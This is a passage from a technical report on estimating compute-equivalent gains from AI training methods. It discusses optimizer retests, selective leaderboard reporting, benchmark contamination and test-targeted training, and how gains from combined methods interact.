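The clearest early gain came from layer stacking, which trains a shallow network, then copies its layers to make a deeper one. The table shows T5's scores on an instruction-following test. To calculate the last column, one can interpolate between the baseline's scores at 12 and 24 hours to estimate how long it would take to match layer stacking.

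| Training time | Baseline | Layer stacking | Gain in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 | 2.8 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 | 1.7 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 | 0.7 |

If time on the same computer is a fair measure of compute, the last column is the CEG. A developer who stopped at 6 hours could truthfully report a large gain, even though the method was harmful at 24 hours. The intermediate figures are imprecise because scores varied by up to 0.4 points between runs. The pattern was less clear for BERT. After 24 hours, layer stacking was still a point ahead on the GLUE language tasks, but the baseline's scores varied by about as much.

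In the best-known retest of current optimizers, Wen and colleagues found that the AdamW baseline in at least five earlier papers used settings taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made that baseline up to twice as efficient for a model with 100 million parameters. A well-tuned optimizer with no real advantage could therefore have seemed twice as fast as AdamW, the gain that many of the papers claimed.

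Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and calculated how many training tokens AdamW would need to match each alternative's loss. Model size was the same in each comparison, so the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of training compute, and the speed-up is a CEG.

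| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Retest, up to about 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain |
| MARS | 2 | under 1.2 on average for optimizers of this type |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average for optimizers of this type |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 |

Soap's claim held up best, and its developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's developers also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with full shuffling, so the baseline was still weak.

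At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speed-up of about 1.1 did not improve benchmark scores. With the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten tests and Muon 67.0%. Muon also uses up to about 10% more computation per step in a good implementation, which the token ratio does not include. Its net CEG at that size could therefore be very close to 1, although Qiu and colleagues found larger gains with different rules for adjusting the settings.

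Careful researchers can still disagree about which method is best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared 11 methods on models with up to 720 million parameters. It ranked MARS and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above MARS. Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size, the number of tokens processed per step, explains most of the difference. The other team used at most 100,000 tokens per step in its most thorough tests, a setting that favors MARS. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000, and they also used higher learning rates for larger models. Their explanation is plausible, but they are defending their own results. Researchers who report a CEG for an optimizer should also report the batch size.

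### Choosing among private versions of a model

Developers can also select the best of several models before publishing anything. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

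To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error of about 20 points for each score. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

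They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A company that releases the better version then gives its users a better model, so only the part of the gap that comes from luck is an error. The effect of submitting more versions is harder to estimate because the study's simulation results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

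The audit supports the claim that selection was possible, but it doesn't measure how much Meta gained, because the researchers had no access to the private versions' final scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The problem doesn't depend on their data, though, because anyone who picks the highest of several noisy scores will overestimate the winner on average.

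Selective reporting makes a CEG too high if it favors the improved model, and too low if it favors the plain models on the scaling curve. For example, if a company tests 27 versions of its new model but only one of the old, and reports the best result for each, the CEG of the upgrade will be too high.

### Why a published gain can be too low

Many published compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) are lower bounds from matched pairs, but people often quote "above 20" as if it meant 20. This understates the gain, which can offset some of the bias from selection, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

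A new method can also be badly tuned. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that reusing AdamW's settings can put a new optimizer at an unfair disadvantage. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW (weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters during training). By the formula above, if a method has a true CEG of 1.4 but its settings make it use 60% more compute than necessary, its measured CEG against a perfect baseline is about 0.9.

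This is a particular concern for the retests of model designs, because both teams deliberately used the same settings for every version. They argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. That is sensible for a developer who wants an easy improvement, but it doesn't show the best a method can do. Narang and colleagues did try 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the original settings, and tuning lowered the loss after short training from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the plain model's 2.182.

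A retest that includes tuning can also underrate a method. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, models trained with Lion scored about 71 on GLUE after 24 hours, compared with 78 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues later found Lion at most 5% slower than AdamW. The two teams used different types of model, so both results may be right, but the earlier one could also reflect poor settings.

Retests can also give misleading results when they implement only part of a method. HyperConnections, which adds parallel paths between layers, lowered accuracy by 2 points in the 2026 retest, and training failed at the larger size. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their software supported only part of HyperConnections, and that the method's developers had reported benefits for a far larger model. The retest is therefore weak evidence about the original version.

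Methods also improve after publication. Researchers have extended chain-of-thought prompting by having the model plan first or ask itself follow-up questions. Wen and colleagues improved Muon by giving different parts of the network separate learning rates. A CEG from a method's first paper can therefore be too high for the method as published but too low for the version developers use a few years later.

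### Methods that companies do not publish

Independent researchers can retest only methods they know about. Zhao and colleagues, for example, required a public implementation or enough detail to reproduce the method. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *ArchSpace* that companies' public reports rarely explain which ideas worked, which the developers abandoned, and why. They set up a public platform where researchers can record failed trials as well as successes, but it can't include experiments that companies keep private.

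The methods a large company selects could be much better than the average published method, so the retests don't show that companies' own methods bring little benefit. Most proposed changes fail, but a large company can try hundreds, test the best ones on bigger models and keep only those that still help. However, its early estimates for the best ones are biased upward because they are the highest of many noisy results, and outsiders can't tell whether a figure the company releases comes from the early trials or from a later check.

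Muon shows how little we can learn from a company's choice of optimizer. Wen and colleagues predicted from their fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Yet the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model, trained it with a version of Muon. They presumably saw some advantage, but their decision doesn't show how large it was or how many alternatives they had rejected.

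## Training aimed at the benchmark

A newer model sometimes outscores an older one because its training prepared it for that test. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) calculated from the two scores attributes those points to the newer model's method, as if the older model could have gained them only with more training compute.

The best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It is generally considered a fault, though often an accidental one. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study a broader practice, training on the test task, which they consider legitimate. It means using knowledge of a test when designing the training, without necessarily including any of the test's questions. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed instructions and answers into the main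 training text, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering.

Training data can include the same problem as a test question in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers usually filter out contamination by looking for matching strings of text, but no single filter that the team tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

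### How the extra points become compute

Suppose a method really adds g points, targeted material adds another t, and plain models gain b points from each tenfold increase in compute. The older models on the baseline curve never saw the material, so the curve stays where it was and the calculation gives:

log₁₀(CEG) = (g + t) / b

The targeted material therefore multiplies the CEG by 10^(t/b). With contamination, t is the share of questions that leaked times the rise in accuracy on them. If 10% of the questions leaked and accuracy on those rose from 50% to 100%, t is 5 points. The CEG is then about 3 times too high if the slope b is 10 points, and 10 times too high if b is 5 points.

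Training on the test task can contribute to t on every question, including questions not yet written. A model that has practiced choosing among lettered options will do better on any test in that format. Replacing the questions removes the effect of contamination but not the effect of this practice.

### Giving older and newer models the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which had gone through the main training run but no separate fine-tuning. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports, by fitting:

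accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is training compute, c is the log compute at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and refitted the equation. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

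| Test | Newer models' lead, in points | Lead after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining leads is statistically significant. Contamination probably explains little of the original lead on the multiple-choice tests. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a different format, in which the model's answer is the option it rates most likely to follow the question. In that format, the newer models had almost no lead on ARC, HellaSwag or MMLU. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better mainly at handling lettered options.

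The same experiments suggest how large the error in a CEG could be. Fine-tuning the older models on 64,000 examples lowered the compute at which MMLU scores rise above chance from 1.3 × 10²² to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake this for a method with a CEG of about 23.

Training methods may still have improved even if newer models have no lead over older ones after fine-tuning. The newer models tended to be trained on far more text for their size than is compute-optimal, which should have put them at a disadvantage at equal compute. They matched the older models anyway, which suggests some real improvement.

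### Correcting the CEG

To correct a CEG for unequal preparation, researchers fine-tune the improved model and every plain model on the same task material, excluding the test questions. They use enough material that earlier differences in exposure stop mattering. Then they refit the baseline curve to the new scores and recalculate the CEG.

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Original score | Score after equal preparation |
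|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, small | 10²² | 40% | 52% |
| Plain, medium | 10²³ | 50% | 60% |
| Plain, large | 10²⁴ | 60% | 68% |
| Improved | 10²³ | 62% | 64% |

In the original scores, the improved model leads by 12 points and the slope is 10, so the CEG is 10^(12/10), or about 16. After preparation, the lead is 4 points and the slope is 8, so the CEG is 10^(4/8), or about 3.2. Using the new lead with the old slope would have given 2.5. Preparing only the plain models would have given 1.8, which is too low because the improved model also gains a little from preparation.

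The choice of fine-tuning data can change the measured result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose reinforcement learning instead, starting with one solved example. The model then practices on the test's own questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded for whichever answer it gives most often. Changing the solved example moved the results by less than a point. To check that models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the test and scored the other half, and got almost the same results.

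In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. That lead almost vanished when all the models received equal preparation for the benchmark. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its advantage.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for multiple-choice tests. The preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it gives the base model some of the same training that several of the fine-tuned versions were meant to demonstrate. A CEG corrected in this way measures what a training recipe adds beyond a low-compute version of itself. That is useful for choosing between recipes, but it would understate the value of reasoning training as a whole.

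### Fresh questions

Testing models on new questions is a more direct check for contamination. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K. Human solvers managed about 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was no harder. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both.

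Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems in GSM1k, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to lose more. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. These results are compatible with the 19-point lead on GSM8K that disappeared after equal fine-tuning, because a model that was trained on thousands of similar problems will also do well on GSM1k.

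The models in both studies are now old, and contamination has since become much worse in at least some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models on 20 benchmarks by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions and their answers word for word, including 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models.

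That adjustment is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but the published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not reproduce. On HumanEval, it solved all six problems it did not reproduce. If the GSM8K questions it did not reproduce were really new to it, contamination added only about 5 points to that score. However, the contamination test counted only exact copies, so the model may have trained on those questions too. The t in the formula could be anything from 5 to 74 points, and only a fresh test could narrow that range.

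Models that developers have trained further to work as agents also show signs of the problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment that slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 76% to 62%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so these drops are upper estimates of the effect of familiarity. Stronger evidence comes from another benchmark, where Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor, although nothing Kimi K3.1 Pro had been shown contained those rules.

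The evidence for the leading closed models is mixed. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers hid parts of multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three succeeded far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. This suggests they had some exposure to the existing benchmarks, but doesn't show how much it raised their scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

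Some benchmarks keep adding questions to stay ahead of the training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) lists LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which collect recently released questions and programming problems. For a CEG, the safest choice is a time-split test, which uses only questions published after the training data of every compared model ends. Researchers have to run all the plain models on the new questions, because a baseline curve built from older published scores would be for a different test.

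### Is targeted training real progress?

Some researchers see no need to correct for training aimed at the benchmark, because people want models that solve mathematics problems and write code, and training on those tasks makes the models more useful. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their own work, noting that developers might do well enough by covering all common tasks in training, even if models generalize poorly beyond them. The opposing view is that a CEG is supposed to represent extra training compute, which tends to help across many tasks, whereas gains from targeted training often don't extend beyond the test.

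Spiesberger and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether gains from training on benchmark questions carry over to other tests. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. Accuracy on the other half also rose, from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but it stayed flat on a related test of detective puzzles. That is weak evidence against wider benefits, because the model was close to random guessing on the puzzles throughout. In contrast, training on reworded exercises from MBPP, a programming test, raised accuracy on unseen MBPP problems by 7 points and on HumanEval, a separate programming test, by 12.

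In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple and elsewhere directly measured the effect of targeting benchmarks in terms of training compute. They ranked web documents by similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and trained models on the top tenth. In one of their two data collections, they removed text that overlapped with the tests and still found a CEG of 4.7 over unfiltered text. In the other, the CEG for individual tests ranged from 1.8 to 10.4.

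On 39 other benchmarks, however, a large model trained on the targeted text averaged 44.2, while one trained on DCLM-Baseline, a standard filtered dataset, averaged 46.3. When the researchers targeted those 39 benchmarks instead, the resulting model matched or beat the DCLM-Baseline model on the original ten. Targeting a wide range of tasks therefore seems to build abilities that carry over to other tests, while targeting ten popular tests improves some abilities partly by weakening others.

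Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, guesses that training aimed at benchmarks should make people only "slightly more skeptical" of estimates of fast software progress, because models do generalize to some extent. He says he wishes he could be more precise. He notes that Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of software progress partly because of such training in a well-known forecast of AI timelines, and that Tom Davidson used a similar argument in his work on how quickly AI might take off.

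Ho's judgment is reasonable for progress over several years. If targeting inflated the total gain over four years by a factor of 3, the annual rate would be too high by only about 30%, although the error would be larger if targeting kept intensifying. The judgment is too mild for a single method on a single test, where targeting can account for most of the measured gain. The most useful question is whether users want the skill the model practiced. They have some use for arithmetic problem solving outside GSM8K but very little for choosing the right letter on MMLU.

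### When the baseline had the advantage

The bias reverses if the plain models trained on the test's material and the improved model did not. For example, the cleaner DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base trails ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base by 7 points on the original averages but leads by 8 when reproduced questions earn no credit. If ERNIE were the baseline and the two had used the same compute, the original averages would suggest a CEG below 1.

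A milder version of this problem occurs when the baseline was also developed using benchmark results. The examples for DCLM-Baseline's text filter were chosen by trying out candidates and checking their benchmark results. The CEG of the Apple team's targeted selection is 4.7 when measured against unfiltered text, but 1.8 when measured against DCLM-Baseline. Some of the difference arises because DCLM-Baseline's text really is better, and the rest because that dataset was already targeted at benchmarks.

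Uneven exposure to the benchmark within the baseline family distorts the slope, as does a poor balance between model size and data. For example, the CEG comes out too low if the larger plain models are also more recent and had more practice on the test. Equal preparation corrects this only if researchers prepare every model on the curve, including any that look too weak to benefit. In the 2023 comparison, those models often gained the most.

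## Measuring several methods in combination

A finished model combines many methods, but researchers usually measure each method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) separately and multiply the results to estimate the total. Few experiments have checked such a product against a direct measurement. In two recent ones that did, the product was too high.

### What it means for gains to multiply

Suppose method A has a CEG of 2 and method B has a CEG of 3, whatever other methods the model uses. A model with both then has a CEG of 6. On a logarithmic scale, the gains add:

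log(joint CEG) = log(CEG of A) + log(CEG of B)

An interaction is a departure from this rule:

interaction factor = joint CEG / (CEG of A × CEG of B)

A factor of 1 means that the gains multiply exactly. A factor below 1 means that the methods overlap, or are sub-multiplicative. This happens when both fix the same weakness, so the second adds little. A factor above 1 means that the methods strengthen each other. For example, Gundlach and colleagues note that the Adam optimizer makes transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used older optimizers.

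Interactions too small to notice in any one pair of methods can add up. Ten methods with a CEG of 1.5 each would have a joint CEG of about 58 if they did not interact. But ten methods form 45 pairs, and if overlap within each pair reduces the joint CEG by 5%, it falls to about 6.

To test whether methods interact, researchers should compare CEGs rather than benchmark points. Suppose scores follow an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, a plain model scores 50%, and either of two methods alone would raise that to 80%. Adding the point gains predicts an impossible 110%. If the CEGs multiply exactly, the two methods together reach 94%, and the 16-point gap is due to the curve flattening near 100% rather than to overlap between the methods.

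### Adding a method and removing one

Researchers can measure a single method by adding it to a plain model or by removing it from a finished one, which is called an ablation. The two experiments give the same CEG only if the method does not interact with the others in the finished model. In this invented example, plain models gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute.

| Model | Score | CEG over the plain model |
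|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 1 |
| With a new training recipe | 36% | 4 |
| With new data | 42% | 16 |
| With both | 44% | 25 |

Adding only the recipe to the plain model gives a CEG of 4, and adding only the data gives 16, so the product is about 63. Removing the recipe from the model that has both lowers the score by only 2 points, a CEG of 1.6, and removing the data lowers it by 8 points, a CEG of 6.3, so the product is 10. The true joint CEG of 25 lies between the two products because adding each method separately counts their overlap twice, while removing each separately doesn't count it at all.

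The pattern reverses when the methods depend on each other. Suppose the recipe alone had scored 32%, the data alone 34%, and both together 44%. The CEGs from adding each method would multiply to 4 and those from removing each to about 160, although the joint CEG is still 25. So a product of removals above the joint CEG is a sign that the methods depend on each other, and a product of additions above it is a sign that they overlap.

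Adding methods one after another always gives the right total, but the credit each method gets depends on the order. In the table, a developer who changes the data first would credit the data with 16 and the recipe with 1.6, while one who changes the recipe first would credit the recipe with 4 and the data with 6.3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes a test in which the developers changed the data, then the architecture, then the training settings. Each change raised the average score further, but its share of the credit might differ in another order.

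### The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues

Gundlach and colleagues reverted single components of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retuned the learning rate each time, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalization, a rescaling step, to an earlier point in each layer. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, a newer activation function 1.17, and a simpler normalization formula 1.09. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

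They then multiplied the individual gains together and compared the result with the measured gap between whole systems, including the retro transformer, which lacks four components introduced after 2017.

| Comparison with the modern transformer | Product of single gains | Measured, from fitted curves | Measured, from individual training curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
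| LSTM | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The two rows are not independent evidence. The prediction of 21.7 is the 3.55 predicted for the four components, multiplied by about 6 for the switch from the LSTM to the retro transformer. The measured 7.9 is the 1.33 measured for the four components, multiplied by the same factor of about 6. Both predictions are therefore too high by a factor of about 2.7, and the whole discrepancy comes from the four components.

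The size of the shortfall depends on how the gap is measured. The main figures come from the fitted scaling curves, but a footnote in the paper gives 2.7 and 5.9 from individual training curves. With the individual curves, the four components together give a gain of 2.7 against the predicted 3.55, a much smaller shortfall. This seems to be the fairer comparison, because the single gains came from ablations without a scaling fit of their own. The fits also use only results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, while a modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10¹⁵, so the 1.33 requires a small extrapolation.

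Gundlach and colleagues describe the gains as sub-multiplicative, but their experiment removed components from a modern system. As the example above shows, when the losses from removing components separately multiply to more than the loss from removing them together, this suggests that the components depend on each other. Their own explanation fits this, as they compare the result to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

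If only pairs of components interact, the joint gain is the geometric mean of the product of the gains measured by removing each component separately and the product of the gains measured by adding each one separately. If the joint gain is 1.33, the product for adding the four components to the old transformer would be only about 0.5, meaning that on balance they made it worse. If the joint gain is 2.7, the product would be about 2.1, which is more plausible. No one has published measurements of the separate additions, which would show which joint gain is right.

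The choice also affects the estimate of total progress since 2012, which includes a discount for this interaction. Using 2.7 instead of 1.33 would roughly double the contribution of the smaller components.

### Combinations in the 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues suspected that methods aimed at the same task would have a joint CEG far below the product of their separate CEGs, but found too few studies that reported both. Even so, the highest CEGs in their survey are for combinations. Anyone using one of these figures has to check whether it measures the whole combination and what is being compared.

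OpenAI trained InstructGPT in two stages. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations raised people's ratings of its answers by more than making the model 30 times larger did. Reinforcement learning then raised them by more than making the model 130 times larger did. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two figures to get "above 3,900". No model trained without these stages could have confirmed this, because the largest had only about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest.

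The product is still more defensible than one based on two separate tests, because the second gain was measured on top of the first. It assumes only that fine-tuning would still be worth a factor of 30 for a model 130 times larger. But the same reasoning can produce almost any number. A carefully written prompt also improved the ratings more than a 130-fold increase in size did, so including it would raise the figure to about 500,000.

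The direct evidence for the combination comes from only three tests: TruthfulQA and two on summarization. The smallest InstructGPT outscored the largest GPT-3 on all three, which gives a CEG above 130.

**WebGPT.** OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser. The survey lists a CEG above 13 for this, and 220 when the model also writes several answers and a second model picks the best. The ratio of these figures, about 17, doesn't measure the benefit of choosing among answers, because the figures come from different questions and different comparisons. The 220 comes from TruthfulQA, where a small model gained more from the combination than from growing to GPT-3's full size. The 13 measures the benefit of eight times as many human demonstrations for a model that was already learning to browse, not the benefit of browsing itself.

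Google's Minerva is PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Its developers also tested it with majority voting, in which the model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. These are the survey's estimates from a straight-line fit.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Science and technical questions from MMLU | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
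| University course problems | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |

The last column gives the CEG from adding voting to a model that already has the fine-tuning. The survey has no figure for voting with plain PaLM, so there is no way to tell whether the two methods overlap or strengthen each other. The ratio of 700 on MATH relies on a log-linear extrapolation that Davidson and colleagues distrust. Their summary gives the combined CEG on science and technical tests as 30 in one place and above 6 in another. The fitted values of 6 and 12 support the lower figure.

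**AlphaCode.** DeepMind's AlphaCode is the most useful of the four because its developers published a score after adding each method. The scores are for a model with about 1 billion parameters, which writes 1,000 programs for each contest problem and submits ten. A problem counts as solved if any of the ten is correct.

| Methods added so far | Problems solved | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
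| Extra training on filling in hidden words | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering, an adjustment to the training objective | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Problem tags and difficulty ratings | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Labels for correct and incorrect solutions | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD, a method for learning from existing solutions | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Grouping programs that behave alike | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Three of the six steps lowered the score, so most of the combination's improvement came from two or three steps. The changes of a point or less may be noise. The tags and ratings could also have been useful in another order, since the developers tested them only before adding the labels.

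The joint CEG does not depend on the order in which the methods are added. A model with about 300 million parameters and all six methods solved 7.5% of problems, more than the plain 1-billion-parameter model, which had used about six times the training compute, so the joint CEG is above 6. The smaller model also solved more problems when both wrote 10,000, 100,000 or a million programs per problem. With all six methods, increasing the number of programs from 1,000 to a million had a CEG above 100, but that figure applies only to a model that already has the other methods, and the increase takes a thousand times the inference compute.

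### New data and new recipes together

Patel and Han provide the clearest direct comparison for main training runs because they tested the data and model recipes of 2019 to 2025 both separately and together. The model recipes include changes to the architecture, optimizer and training settings. The gains below are for a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han published the six-year gains of 12.0 and 3.7, and the other six-year figures are calculated from the yearly rates.

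| Change | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | about 44 |
| Both together, measured directly | 1.57 | about 15 |

The joint gain is about a third of the product, and random error is unlikely to explain the difference. Patel and Han put the joint yearly gain between 1.49 and 1.65, one standard deviation either way. Even if both separate gains were at the bottom of their ranges, their product would be 1.73. Patel and Han warn that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger, because they tuned little besides the learning rate.

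Yet they also conclude that data and recipe gains are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of seven datasets and seven recipes at about a third of the top budget, and a model that adds one effect for the dataset and one for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores. The rest is interaction and noise, which they cannot separate because they trained each combination only once.

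An additive model can fit well even when an interaction matters a lot. In the invented example above, with scores of 30%, 36%, 42% and 44%, an additive model explains 97% of the variation. But the recipe adds 6 points with the old data and only 2 with the new, so the joint CEG is 25 instead of the 63 obtained by multiplying the separate CEGs. The share of variation explained depends mostly on large effects that are already well known, so it is a poor test of whether CEGs multiply.

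Overlap is the simplest explanation for the shortfall, but a change of scale could contribute. A model with the new data matches the old one at a twelfth of the compute, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying by 3.7 assumes that the newer recipe saves the same share of compute at that scale as at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the recipe helps smaller runs less, the product is too high even without overlap. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure the recipe's gain with the old data and again with the new data, at the same compute.

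In either case, 15 is the better figure for six years of progress at this scale. Multiplying the two headline numbers gives a figure three times too high.

### What it costs to test combinations

Measuring the joint CEG of a finished system takes relatively little compute, because it requires only two versions of the model, one with all the methods and one with none. *Apertus* (2025) describes a similar comparison for an open language model. The developers first tested changes one at a time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined the successful ones in a 3-billion-parameter model, which reached the same training loss as the baseline with 30–40% fewer tokens. That is a joint CEG of about 1.4 to 1.7.

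Finding out which methods interact takes far more training runs. Suppose researchers want to study ten methods at four model sizes, with three random seeds and five learning rates. Each combination of methods then takes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 runs.

| Design | Combinations | Runs | Typical error in one method's CEG | Typical error in a pair's interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 1,024 | 61,440 | 0.4% | 1% |
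| Baseline, each method alone, and each pair | 56 | 3,360 | 10% | 15% |
| Fractional design | 32 | 1,920 | 2.5% | cannot separate all pairs |

The errors are for one model size, at the best learning rate for each combination. They are calculated by assuming that random variation between runs is equivalent to changing compute by about 13%, which is roughly what the repeated runs of Zhao and colleagues imply.

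Testing every combination of methods would reveal all their interactions, including those that appear only when three or more methods are present, but almost no one has enough compute to do it. If each model size takes ten times the compute of the one below, the largest size accounts for about 90% of the total compute.

Testing ten methods singly and in pairs shows how any two behave on an otherwise plain model. It would usually detect an interaction of 30% or more, but not one of 5%. Yet 5% interactions across all 45 pairs could reduce the joint CEG by a factor of ten. The tests also can't show whether two methods interact differently when the other eight are present.

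A fractional design tests a balanced selection of combinations. Each method is present in half of the 32 combinations and absent from the other half, so every run helps to measure every method. The design therefore gives smaller errors than testing singles and pairs, with fewer runs. It averages each method's CEG over many versions of the model, and this average is usually closer to what a developer needs than the gain on a plain model.

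The drawback is aliasing, in which two effects always appear together and so can't be estimated separately. A design with 32 combinations allows 31 independent comparisons. Ten are needed to estimate the effects of the individual methods, which leaves 21 for the interactions between 45 pairs. Repeating the runs reduces noise but doesn't separate aliased effects. A design with 128 combinations could estimate every pair's interaction separately, with a typical error of about 2.5%, if interactions among three or more methods are negligible, but it would take 7,680 runs.

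### A fractional test of five methods

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tests five changes to a model with about 51 million parameters. Its fractional design covers 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each trained twice on 300 million tokens. The table shows how much each change lowered the validation loss on average.

| Change | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | 0.098 |
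| Muon optimizer | 0.051 |
| Replacing most attention layers with a form of running memory | 0.037 |
| Extra normalization | 0.019 |
| A gate on the output of attention | −0.002 |

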